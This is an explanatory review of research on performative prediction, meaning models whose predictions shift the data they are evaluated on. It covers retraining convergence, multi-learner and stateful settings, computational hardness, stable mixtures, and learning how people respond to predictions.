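# Performative prediction: the research that followed the 2020 framework

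## What is performative prediction, and how did it become a field?

Performative prediction is a field of machine learning that studies predictions that change the outcomes they forecast. For example, when a video platform's recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. Conversely, when a navigation service reports that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and the route fills up. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses these cases to illustrate self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions. Performativity is the general term for a prediction's influence on its own target, whether that target is a single outcome or a whole body of data.

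Economists worried about this long before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that any authoritative forecast of the economy would invalidate itself, because people would react to it and change the quantities it predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year on election forecasts, showed that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where R(ŷ) = ŷ and the forecast comes true.

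This proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster would need to know the whole function R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and might never find the right number. Jordan (1980), however, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events* and showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Meanwhile, statistics and machine learning developed on the assumption that data come from a fixed source that predictions cannot change.

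### The 2020 framework

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and kept the rest of the standard theory. In its opening example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Engineers usually treat such effects as distribution shift, a change in the data after a model goes into use, and retrain the model on newer data. The paper's central question is where repeated retraining leads.

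A model is a list of numbers θ, its parameters. A data point z holds a person's features, such as income and age, together with the outcome, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that person. Ordinary learning looks for the θ with the smallest average loss on one fixed distribution. In the new framework, the distribution depends on the model. Perdomo and colleagues describe this dependence with a function called the distribution map, where D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying model θ. The definition leaves the mechanism open, so it covers loan applicants who rearrange their finances as well as drivers who change route. It does assume that the population has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must give the same distribution.

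Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best fit to the data it produces:

Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) for every θ.

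Retraining, formally called repeated risk minimization, replaces the model θ_t with the model θ_{t+1} that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_t)). A model is stable exactly when retraining leaves it unchanged.

### Why retraining can settle down

A stable model is guaranteed to exist only if the population's reaction has some regularity. Suppose the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, its loss is the squared error, and the outcome is 0 whenever θ is at least ½ and 1 whenever θ is lower. Each retraining sets θ to the latest outcome, which then changes, so θ alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The 1954 argument needed continuity for the same reason.

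The 2020 paper asks for somewhat more than continuity. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is a heap of sand, W is the smallest average distance you would have to move the sand to reshape it into the other. So ε bounds how far the data distribution can shift per unit change in the model's parameters.

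Two further conditions concern the loss. Strong convexity with constant γ means that the loss, as a function of θ, curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. It then has a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from there. Smoothness with constant β means that this slope changes by at most β when the parameters, or the data point, move by one unit. The theorem combines the three constants into ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point at the rate

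‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart. The datasets they produce differ by at most εd. At the model that best fits the first dataset, the slope of the average loss is zero. Switching to the second dataset changes the slope at that point by at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the best fit to the second dataset is at most βεd/γ, or ρd, away. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks all distances in this way has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly leads to it.

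Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. The need for strong convexity is surprising, because in ordinary learning it mostly just speeds up convergence. If the loss is βyθ, it is linear in θ and so not strongly convex. With θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ, retraining from any starting point except 0 ends up flipping between 1 and −1, however weakly the outcome responds to θ. Retraining can also fail when ρ is 1 or more, even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex.

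### A platform that promotes a product

Suppose a platform chooses how much effort θ to spend on promotion. Effort costs θ²/2 and brings in revenue zθ, where z is demand, so the loss is θ²/2 − zθ. Promotion also raises demand, whose mean is 1 + 0.25θ. The slope of the loss is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1. The sensitivity and ρ are both 0.25.

For any given mean demand, the best effort equals that demand. A platform that starts with no promotion observes a mean demand of 1 and sets θ = 1. Demand rises to 1.25, the platform raises its effort to match, and demand then rises to 1.3125. The sequence converges to 4/3, and each round cuts the remaining distance to a quarter of its previous value. When effort is 4/3, mean demand is also 4/3, so the platform's analysts see no reason in the data to change it. The performative risk there is −0.889, a profit of 0.889.

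The platform could do better, however, by choosing θ = 2. Substituting mean demand into the loss gives PR(θ) = 0.25θ² − θ, which reaches its minimum of −1 at that point. Retraining would not stay there, because mean demand at θ = 2 is 1.5, and an analyst who took that demand as given would cut promotion to 1.5.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain such gaps by splitting performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it, then

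PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the candidate's loss on present data, which ordinary learning reduces. The bracket is the change in loss from moving the population, and reducing it is steering. If the platform's current effort is φ = 4/3 and the candidate is θ = 2, the first term is −0.667, which is worse than the platform's current loss of −0.889. But the additional promotion raises demand enough to make the bracket −0.333, which brings the total loss to −1. Retraining minimizes only the first term, so it stops at 4/3.

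Steering outcomes can lower a model's loss even when the loss measures only forecasting error. In an example from the 2020 paper, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias grows with the model's own score. With a built-in tilt of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.25, the stable model predicts a 76.7 percent chance for the favoured side, which matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 90 percent when the true chance is 80 percent. It still has the lower squared error (0.170 against 0.179), because the exaggerated score makes the coin more lopsided and thus easier to predict.

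Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. In the promotion example, with effort capped at 2, the bound is 1 and the true distance is 2/3. A learner that settles for stability therefore loses little when people react weakly, but the bound guarantees little when they react strongly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies outcome performativity, the case in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their features. It gives what the 1954 papers lacked, an efficient procedure for finding forecasts that match the outcomes they cause, both on average and within each of a chosen collection of subgroups. The procedure works even if outcomes jump discontinuously with the forecast. Perdomo also constructs a population for which such a predictor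 passes every test of this kind and is performatively stable, yet has a performative risk at least as high as that of any model in the comparison class. Morgenstern's critics had asked whether a public forecast could be correct, and this result shows that a forecast can be correct in this sense and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

A practical advantage of stability is that a learner can check it by collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to those data, and comparing the two. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, where people never hear anything that challenges their beliefs. Optimality has no such check, because a learner generally can't tell from current data how other models would perform once deployed.

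### From a paper to a field

The framework includes an older topic, strategic classification, as a special case. Strategic classification concerns people who change their features to get a better decision, such as applicants who close credit lines to get a better score from a lender's model. The best classifier for an institution that moves first is the performatively optimal one. For their experiments, Perdomo and colleagues used a public credit-scoring dataset and simulated applicants who shifted some of their features by a set amount in response to the classifier. Many later papers also combined real data with simulated reactions.

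By 2024 there was enough material for a three-hour conference tutorial, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic's *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (2024). The first overview of the subject was a survey that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner circulated in 2023 and published in *Statistical Science* in August 2025. It starts with retraining, which repeatedly refits the model to whatever data the population's response produces. It then covers methods that lower performative risk by experiment and assume little beyond bounded sensitivity, followed by methods that assume a specific mechanism behind the response. The last part is about power, both how far a platform can steer its users and how organized users can steer a platform. Two of the field's founders wrote the survey, and it draws mainly on their joint work with Perdomo, Zrnic and Meena Jagadeesan.

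The survey also sets out three differences from the older economics:

- Predictions come from a restricted class of models, which may contain no perfect forecast even when nobody reacts. In the 1954 setting a forecast that matched its outcome had no error left to remove, so a stable forecast was automatically a best one. With imperfect models stability and optimality come apart.
- Performativity can change people's features as well as their outcomes.
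- The economists had in mind one central forecast about an aggregate, such as a price. A machine learning model makes a prediction about each person, and the aggregate shifts because individuals do.

Two broad surveys appeared at the start of 2026, both from outside the founding group. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a manuscript dated 28 December, searched three databases, got 724 results and kept 84 works. They write for practitioners and rely heavily on clinical cases. A model that flags a patient as likely to return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that prevents the return, while a forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment and so cause it. They propose a matrix that rates a model by the strength of its performativity and the severity of the consequences, as a guide to how much intervention it needs.

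Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, sort the methods by how much a learner knows about the distribution map, from a few hard-to-get samples after real deployments up to a full mathematical model. They judge repeated retraining, the subject of the central theorem, feasible only where samples are easy to get, which in practice means in a simulation. The 2020 paper's guarantee for finite data supports this view, since the number of samples it requires in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. Later results weaken the objection by showing that updates from single data points also converge under similar conditions, though more slowly. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the world.

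Some researchers now look for the performatively optimal model through trial deployments or an estimated model of the population's response. Others ask when records of past predictions and outcomes are enough to identify a prediction's causal effect. A third literature, on performative power, measures how much a firm can change the behavior of the people who use its services. Statisticians have also begun to quantify uncertainty. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a central limit theorem that yields confidence intervals, and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) links the validity of prediction ranges to the same quantity that governs whether retraining converges. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the framework to decision-makers who observe only some outcomes, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*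 (2026) studies the retraining of language models.

Convergence to stability has nonetheless remained a main focus, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). Most of that work, including much of the research on learners that share a population, relies on the sensitivity condition of 2020. A recent line of work drops this condition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) puts no restriction on the distribution map and replaces the single stable model with a stable mixture. A stable mixture is a random choice among several models such that no single model would have fitted the resulting data better on average.

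## Does retraining settle down when models share a population or the population remembers?

The 2020 theorem guarantees that retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1, but it assumes one learner and a population that reacts only to the current model. Often neither assumption holds. Several navigation apps direct the same drivers, and what a listener plays next depends on years of recommendations. Researchers at first extended the theorem to such cases by adding conditions. Work from 2026 explains why those conditions were hard to drop and shows that most of them are unnecessary if the learner randomizes among models.

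### Several learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives each of n players its own model, loss and distribution map, and lets each player's data depend on all the players' models. Mapping apps, for instance, all observe the same travel times, which their forecasts jointly influence. Universities receive different applications, but applicants write them with several universities in mind. In a stable equilibrium, each player's model is the best fit to the data that player sees when all the models are in use.

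Write ρᵢ for player i's value of ρ, with sensitivity now measuring how far that player's data move when the whole list of models moves by one unit. Retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

The proof treats all the players' models as one long list of numbers and then follows the single-learner argument. The condition contains a sum of squares because the length of such a list is given by Pythagoras's theorem. The condition gets harder to meet as players join. If each player has a ρ of 0.4, which is well within the limit for a single learner, the square root of the sum is 0.98 with six players, which meets the condition, and 1.06 with seven, which does not.

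This limit is exact in some markets. Suppose n platforms like the one in the promotion example share their customers, so that a unit of effort by any of them raises demand for all of them by 0.25. The left side of the condition is then n/4. Three platforms converge to an effort of 4 each, but with four, everyone's effort rises by 1 every round indefinitely. In other markets the condition is stricter than necessary. Seven lenders in seven separate countries would also score 1.06, but none of them affects the others' data, and each would converge on its own.

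Players who retrain take the data as given. If they accounted for their own effect on the data, they would seek a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. With two platforms in the shared market, retraining leads each to an effort of 2 and a profit of 2, while at the Nash equilibrium each has an effort of 4 and a profit of 4. Narang and colleagues also give algorithms for finding Nash equilibria, but only under much more restrictive conditions. Qiang Li, Chung-Yiu Yau and Hoi-To Wai (2022) studied a cooperative setting in which the agents seek consensus.

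### From stability to chaos

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) examines what happens when agents' joint influence is too large. The agents all forecast the same outcome, as hedge funds do when they forecast a price and then trade on it. The outcome moves against each agent's forecast in proportion to that agent's influence, which might be its capital. Each forecast is a weighted average of features. After each round, an agent shifts weight toward the features that would have reduced its error, and a learning rate η sets the size of the shift.

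For any given group of agents, the forecasts converge if the learning rates are small enough, and in this model the stable point they reach is also optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, there is a level of total influence, L, above which the system can become chaotic.

The mechanism is easiest to see with two features and agents who start with identical models. They then move in step, and one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all. Each round changes it to

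p_{t+1} = p_t / (p_t + (1 − p_t) e^{u(p_t − v)}).

Here v is the stable value and u is proportional to η(1 + L). In the paper's simulations, v is 0.7 and u is 20η(1 + L). Close to 0.7, one update multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 0.21u. Once u exceeds roughly 9.5, each update overshoots 0.7 by more than the previous error. With η = 0.05 and L = 14, u is 15, and successive updates starting from 0.2 give 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47.

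Piliouras and Yu prove that such a system has a cycle of length three. A 1975 theorem of Li and Yorke then implies that it has cycles of every length, along with an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. A single agent with enough influence can produce this behavior. Adding agents raises L, so even very cautious learners reach the threshold if enough of them enter the market. The proof assumes that the agents start out identical, so their corrections never offset one another.

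### Populations that remember

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. One of their rules is

D_t = (1 − a)D_{t−1} + aD(θ_t).

In each round, a fraction a of the population responds to the new model and the rest stays as it was. Setting a = 1 gives the original framework.

In the promotion example with a = 0.5, suppose demand and effort both start at zero. Each round, demand moves halfway toward the level that the current effort would eventually produce. The platform's successive efforts are 0, 0.5, 0.8125 and 1.008, and they approach the same limit as before, 4/3. Each round leaves 62.5 percent of the remaining distance to that limit, compared with 25 percent when the population has no memory.

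Memory only slows retraining under the rule with a, but other kinds of memory can make it fail. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome equals 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the current model, which is retrained to minimize squared error. Without the memory term εd, retraining would converge for any ε below 1. With it, each new model equals 1 plus 2ε times the last one, so retraining diverges once ε exceeds ½. This happens because the rule adds old responses to new ones instead of averaging them, as the rule with a does. If ε is 0.6 and the learner keeps one model in place for a long time, each extra unit of θ eventually raises the outcome by 1.5.

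Their general theorem guarantees convergence if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε bounds the effect of both the old data and the model on the new data. The example where the outcome adds up its past shows that this bound can't be loosened in general. The condition isn't necessary for convergence, though. In the promotion example, the efforts converge even though ε is 0.5 and β/γ is 1, which makes the expression exactly 1.

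People may also differ in how quickly they hear about a new model. Brown and colleagues simulated a lender facing three groups, each a copy of a public credit dataset with 18,357 people. One group responded to the current model, another to the previous model and the third to the one before that. When the lender retrained every round, the quickest group received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. The gap was 2.09 percent when the lender waited three rounds between retrainings so that everyone could catch up. Both gaps later disappeared. Waiting required fewer retrainings when people's responses were weak or moderate, but it took more rounds in total.

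A learner whose current choice changes the situation it faces later has a reinforcement learning problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that specialized methods can still be more efficient than general reinforcement learning, because the learner sees samples from the current population as well as a score for its last action. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest long-run loss if the learner deploys it forever. This definition excludes strategies that switch between models.

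Newer work separates the part of the data that responds to predictions from the part that doesn't. Jaewook Lee and Tijana Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes it, mixes D(θ_t) with a second distribution that changes over time for reasons outside the model. The sensitivity condition still applies to D(θ_t). According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Moritz Hardt's 2026 work on retraining with memory splits the distribution map in a similar way and shows that retraining converges to stable signals in the data.

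### Why one stable model can be hard to find

Most of these convergence results need people's responses to be weak in some sense. Piliouras and Yu's result restricts the learning rates instead, but it applies only when outcomes move against the forecasts linearly. In January 2026, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even one stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1. This is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm, retraining or otherwise, can find stable models in general when responses are strong.

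PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but no generally efficient way to find it is known. Its best-known member is finding a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize, but his proof doesn't give a fast way to find one. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and an efficient algorithm for any of them could be adapted to solve all the others efficiently. So a fast general method for finding stable models would also yield one for finding Nash equilibria, which most researchers doubt exists.

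The hard cases resemble the promotion example with many kinds of effort. The loss is ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, and the population responds to θ with z = g(θ). The best fit to a given z is θ = z, so a stable model is a fixed point of g. Now take any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This g has the same fixed points as T. If λ is small, g is close to the identity function, which has a sensitivity of 1, so ρ is barely above 1.

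When λ is small, g may only slightly move a point that T moves a long way, so the hardness result for ρ just above 1 applies only to precise solutions. Anagnostides and colleagues count a model as within tolerance δ if, judging only by the slope of the loss on the data that the model produces, switching to any other allowed model would lower the loss by at most δ. With a quadratic loss and a linear response, finding such a model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for a tolerance of 0.001 and about 1.68 for 0.01. Efficient algorithms exist if ρ exceeds 1 by much less than the tolerance.

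They also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any conjecture about PPAD. If an algorithm can learn about the population only by submitting a model and seeing which model retraining would produce, the number of steps it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Randomizing among past models

Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo avoid this barrier in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, which they first released in February 2026 and revised in November. They look for a stable mixture μ instead of a single model. A mixture is δ-stable if, for every alternative model θ′,

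E[Risk(θ, D(θ))] ≤ E[Risk(θ′, D(θ))] + δ,

where the averages are over models θ drawn from μ. People respond to whichever model the learner happens to draw. The learner has no reason to retrain if no single alternative would have done better on the resulting data as a whole.

Their method comes from online learning, which studies algorithms that receive data one round at a time, without assumptions about where the data come from. An algorithm's external regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model on the same data, with the data taken as given. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round is guaranteed to fall to zero, whatever data arrive. Gradient descent with shrinking steps has this property for convex losses, and refitting to all past data has it for strongly convex losses.

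Farina and Perdomo's theorem says that if a learner runs any deterministic no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random, the resulting mixture is δ-stable on average over the sampled data, with δ equal to the regret divided by T. To prove it, choose any challenger θ′ and ask how much lower its expected loss would have been, on average, on the data that the T models produced. That advantage has two parts:

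- **The advantage on the data points actually drawn.** The best fixed model beats the learner on these by the regret, so the challenger's average advantage is at most the regret divided by T.
- **The sampling error.** This is the gap between expected losses and losses on the points drawn. The learner fixes each model before drawing that round's data point, so each round's error averages zero whatever happened earlier. The total therefore averages zero too, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

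The proof assumes nothing about how people respond. No-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees the model and then picks the worst possible data, so they also hold for any real population. The result therefore covers responses that jump at a threshold, which the sensitivity condition rules out. Such a jump occurs when Wisconsin schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

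In the earlier example, the outcome switches from 1 to 0 when θ passes ½, so plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the outcome is still 1 at θ = ½, refitting to all past outcomes gives the models 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5. (The paper prints a formula in which the models approach ½ from below, but applying the rule gives these values.) The models approach ½ as the outcomes split evenly between 0 and 1, and no fixed model does better than ½ on such data. In this case, ½ is also the performatively optimal model.

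A company that retrains only on its newest data may have high regret forever, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. An equal mixture of the alternating models 0 and 1 has an average loss of 1, while the fixed model ½ would have lost only ¼ on the same data.

Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to several players with almost the same proof. If each player runs a no-regret algorithm, a random draw from their joint history is stable for all of them, however many there are and however strongly they affect one another. The draw must take every player's model from the same round, because the players' models may have become correlated. This result is consistent with the chaos Piliouras and Yu found, because their agents never reduce their learning rates, whereas the gradient methods in the theorem take smaller and smaller steps. A mixture can also be stable while its individual models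 keep moving.

The result is weaker when the population remembers. It guarantees that the learner's models did about as well over the whole period as any fixed model would have done on the same data, which is close to restating the no-regret property. If the population has no memory, the learner can stop, draw from the mixture and expect the same stability. But when the population remembers, drawing old models again creates a new history, and the guarantee for the old history need not apply to it.

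### How many deployments it takes

For a general convex loss, the average regret of gradient descent after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T. Reducing it to 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, and each round requires deploying a new model. A large platform may collect plenty of data every day but deploy new models only a few dozen times a year.

In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cut the number of deployments to about d log(1/δ) for a model with d parameters. After each deployment, the learner estimates the average slope of the loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, another model can have lower loss on those data only if it lies on the downhill side of the deployed model. The learner discards the other side, deploys a new model near the middle of what remains, and repeats. Once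 the remaining region is tiny, almost every alternative does no better than at least one of the deployed models on the data that model produced. The learner can then, without further deployments, compute weights for a mixture of the deployed models that no alternative noticeably outperforms.

When δ is smaller than about 1/d, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But the count grows with d, so the saving is largest for small models and fine tolerances. For a model with millions of parameters, d log(1/δ) is in the millions.

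The paper also shows how to get from a mixture to the original goal of a single stable model. Under the 2020 framework's smoothness, strong convexity and sensitivity conditions, the learner can average the parameters of all the models in the mixture. This works whenever ρ is at most 1. No earlier method had a guarantee for finite data when ρ is exactly 1.

### What stability doesn't guarantee

These results still need a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture has a stability gap of at least ¼. The loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the model θ moves away from the outcome z. If the outcome always equals the model's prediction, every model between 0 and 1 has a loss of 1. But for any mixture of these models, switching to the better of 0 and 1 would have lowered the average loss by at least ¼. The limitation is serious because a neural network's loss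 is generally not convex in its parameters.

A stable mixture is also a weaker goal than a stable model. An institution has to be willing to choose its model at random, and any one model in the mixture may fit its own data badly, as models 0 and 1 did above.

Even a single stable model may be a bad one. John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in 2021 that stable models can have the highest performative risk of all, as do the well-calibrated forecasts that Perdomo constructed in 2025. This can happen even when ρ is below 1. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for some event, which then occurs with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Under squared error ρ is 0.8, so retraining must converge. Starting from 0.9, the forecast moves to 0.82, then 0.756, and eventually 0.5. It is then perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error has risen from 0.154 to 0.25, the highest for any forecast between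 0 and 1. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.10, because either would make the event far more predictable. Farina and Perdomo leave open which natural conditions on people's responses would make stable models optimal as well.

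## How can a learner discover the way people respond to its predictions?

A learner that knew how people respond to its predictions could avoid the bad stable points that retraining sometimes reaches. It could find this out by deploying new models and observing the responses, or by studying records of past predictions and outcomes.

### Trying out models

Performative regret measures what the trials cost. It is a learner's total performative risk minus what the performatively optimal model would have incurred on the data it would itself have produced:

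Reg(T) = [PR(θ_1) − PR(θ_PO)] + … + [PR(θ_T) − PR(θ_PO)].

External regret takes the data as given, so it can leave out this loss entirely. In the promotion example, a platform that stays at the stable effort of 4/3 has no external regret, but its performative regret grows every round by 0.111, the profit it forgoes by not choosing an effort of 2.

The search for a good model resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler can learn what a slot machine pays only by playing it. However, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that a learner sees more than the gambler does. After deploying θ, the learner has a sample of the whole distribution D(θ), and it can compute how any other model θ′ would score on the same data. They call this performative feedback. The score isn't the true performative risk of θ′, because deploying θ′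 would shift the data, but the error has a limit:

|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ Lε‖θ′ − θ‖.

This follows from the sensitivity condition, with L again bounding how fast the loss changes with the data.

Suppose the deployed model has a risk of 0.30, and an untried model scores 0.55 on the same data with an error of at most 0.10. The untried model's true risk is at least 0.45, which is above 0.30, so the learner can discard it without deploying it. In the promotion example with effort capped at 2, L is 2 and ε is 0.25, and a single deployment at 4/3 rules out every effort below 1/3. It does not rule out the best effort, 2, which scores −0.667 at current demand with an error of up to 0.333. The true risk of that effort could therefore be as low as −1, which is its actual value.

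The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues works in phases. In each phase, the learner spreads trial models over the candidates that remain, deploys them in random order, and discards candidates as the data come in. It then halves its error tolerance and repeats the process with a finer spread. It sometimes deploys a model that it already knows is poor, because the data help it to judge promising models nearby. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after T deployments is at most of the order of

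√T + T^{(d+1)/(d+2)} (Lε)^{d/(d+2)}.

Here d is the zooming dimension, which reflects how many near-optimal models the learner has to tell apart. It is small when risk rises steeply around the optimum, and in the worst case it equals the number of parameters.

If ε is 0, people don't respond, and only the √T term remains. The distribution is then the same for every model, so the learner can observe it with one deployment, and the remaining regret comes from sampling error. A standard bandit algorithm, which uses only the risk of each deployed model, would still have to search the space of models. When people do respond, a high dimension makes the search very slow. Average regret falls in proportion to T^{−1/(d+2)}, so halving it takes 8 times as many deployments if d is 1 and 4,096 times as many if d is 10.

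The learner also needs an upper limit on ε in advance. If the platform believed that ε was 0.1, it would calculate that an effort of 2 could not have a risk below −0.8. The platform's current risk is already lower, at −0.889, so it would wrongly discard the best option.

### Assuming a form for the response

A learner that knows the general form of the response can search much faster. In the promotion example, mean demand rises linearly with effort. For linear shifts like this, Jagadeesan and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows only as √T times a factor that depends on the number of parameters.

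The assumed form is usually a simplification. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies what happens when it is wrong. The learner first deploys a range of randomly chosen models and records the resulting data. It then chooses a family of possible responses, such as straight lines, and finds the one that best fits the data. Finally, it computes the best model for the fitted response, without further deployments.

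The excess risk of the resulting model is at most twice the sum of a statistical error and a misspecification error. The statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n with n data points. The misspecification error is the gap between the real response and the best fit within the assumed family, and more data can't remove it.

In one example, a forecaster announces a probability θ for an event, and the announcement changes the true probability to 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ². The forecaster models this response with a straight line. With unlimited data from evenly spread trials, the fitted line leads to a forecast of 0.635, almost exactly the best forecast of 0.634. If the last term is 0.3θ² instead, the line leads to a forecast of 0.964 when the best is 1, and the expected squared error is 0.117 instead of 0.100.

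Lin and Zrnic also ran simulations in which they varied how wrong the assumed response was. The plug-in method quickly reached a risk that reflected the size of this error. A method that assumed no particular form for the response and adjusted the model by trial improved slowly, while plain retraining soon settled on a suboptimal model. Because the responses were simulated, the results don't show how wrong the assumed response would be for real people. Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that their approach may be of little use to a learner who knows almost nothing about the response.

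### Learning from past records

Deploying randomly chosen models is hard to justify in a hospital or a bank, but such institutions may have years of records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when records of features, predictions and outcomes are enough. They assume outcome performativity. A person's features X come from a fixed distribution, the deployed model turns them into a prediction Ŷ, and the outcome Y depends on both. They want to know

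E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to a prediction that people merely happened to receive. This quantity stays the same whichever model is in use. An institution that knows it can evaluate a new model f before deployment by setting ŷ to f(x).

A learner can estimate how predictions affect outcomes by training a second model to predict the outcome Y from the features X and the first model's prediction Ŷ together, a method called predicting from predictions. This is difficult because most deployed models give the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose the deployed model was ŷ = 2x and every recorded outcome equals 3x. The records fit both Y = 3x, under which predictions have no effect, and Y = x + ŷ, under which raising a prediction by 1 raises the outcome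 by 1. If a new model predicts 0 for everyone, outcomes will be 3x under the first law and x under the second.

A causal effect is identifiable when the available data are consistent with only one answer about it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of predictions on outcomes is never identifiable when the deployed model is deterministic, predictions affect outcomes, and the analyst knows nothing further about the form of the relationship. Collecting more records of the same kind would not solve this problem.

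Three conditions can make it possible to learn how predictions affect outcomes. The most dependable is randomness in the predictions. If the deployed model predicts 2x plus noise for a person with feature x, people with the same x get different predictions, and comparing their outcomes isolates the effect. The comparison covers only predictions that the deployed model had some chance of making for those people. Some firms already add noise to protect privacy, but a lender that did so would in effect be assigning interest rates at random, which regulation prevents.

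A learner can also estimate the effect of its predictions when they take only a few values. Suppose a model flags everyone whose x is at least 5, and outcomes jump from 5 to 6 at that cutoff. If the direct effect of x is smooth, the flag must have caused the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it gives the effect for people near the cutoff. To extend the estimate to everyone else, the analyst must assume that features and predictions contribute separately to the outcome, so that a flag has the same effect on everyone.

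The remaining condition is that the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose the model was ŷ = x² + 2x and recorded outcomes equal x² + 3x. An analyst who knows that the direct effect of x is a straight line can infer that the x² came through the prediction, so Y = x + ŷ. Without that outside knowledge, the analyst can't rule out that all of x² + 3x is the direct effect and the predictions did nothing. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect the condition to hold often because modern models are so large. However, a model trained to forecast outcomes may end up with much the same shape as the direct relationship, and then it fails the condition.

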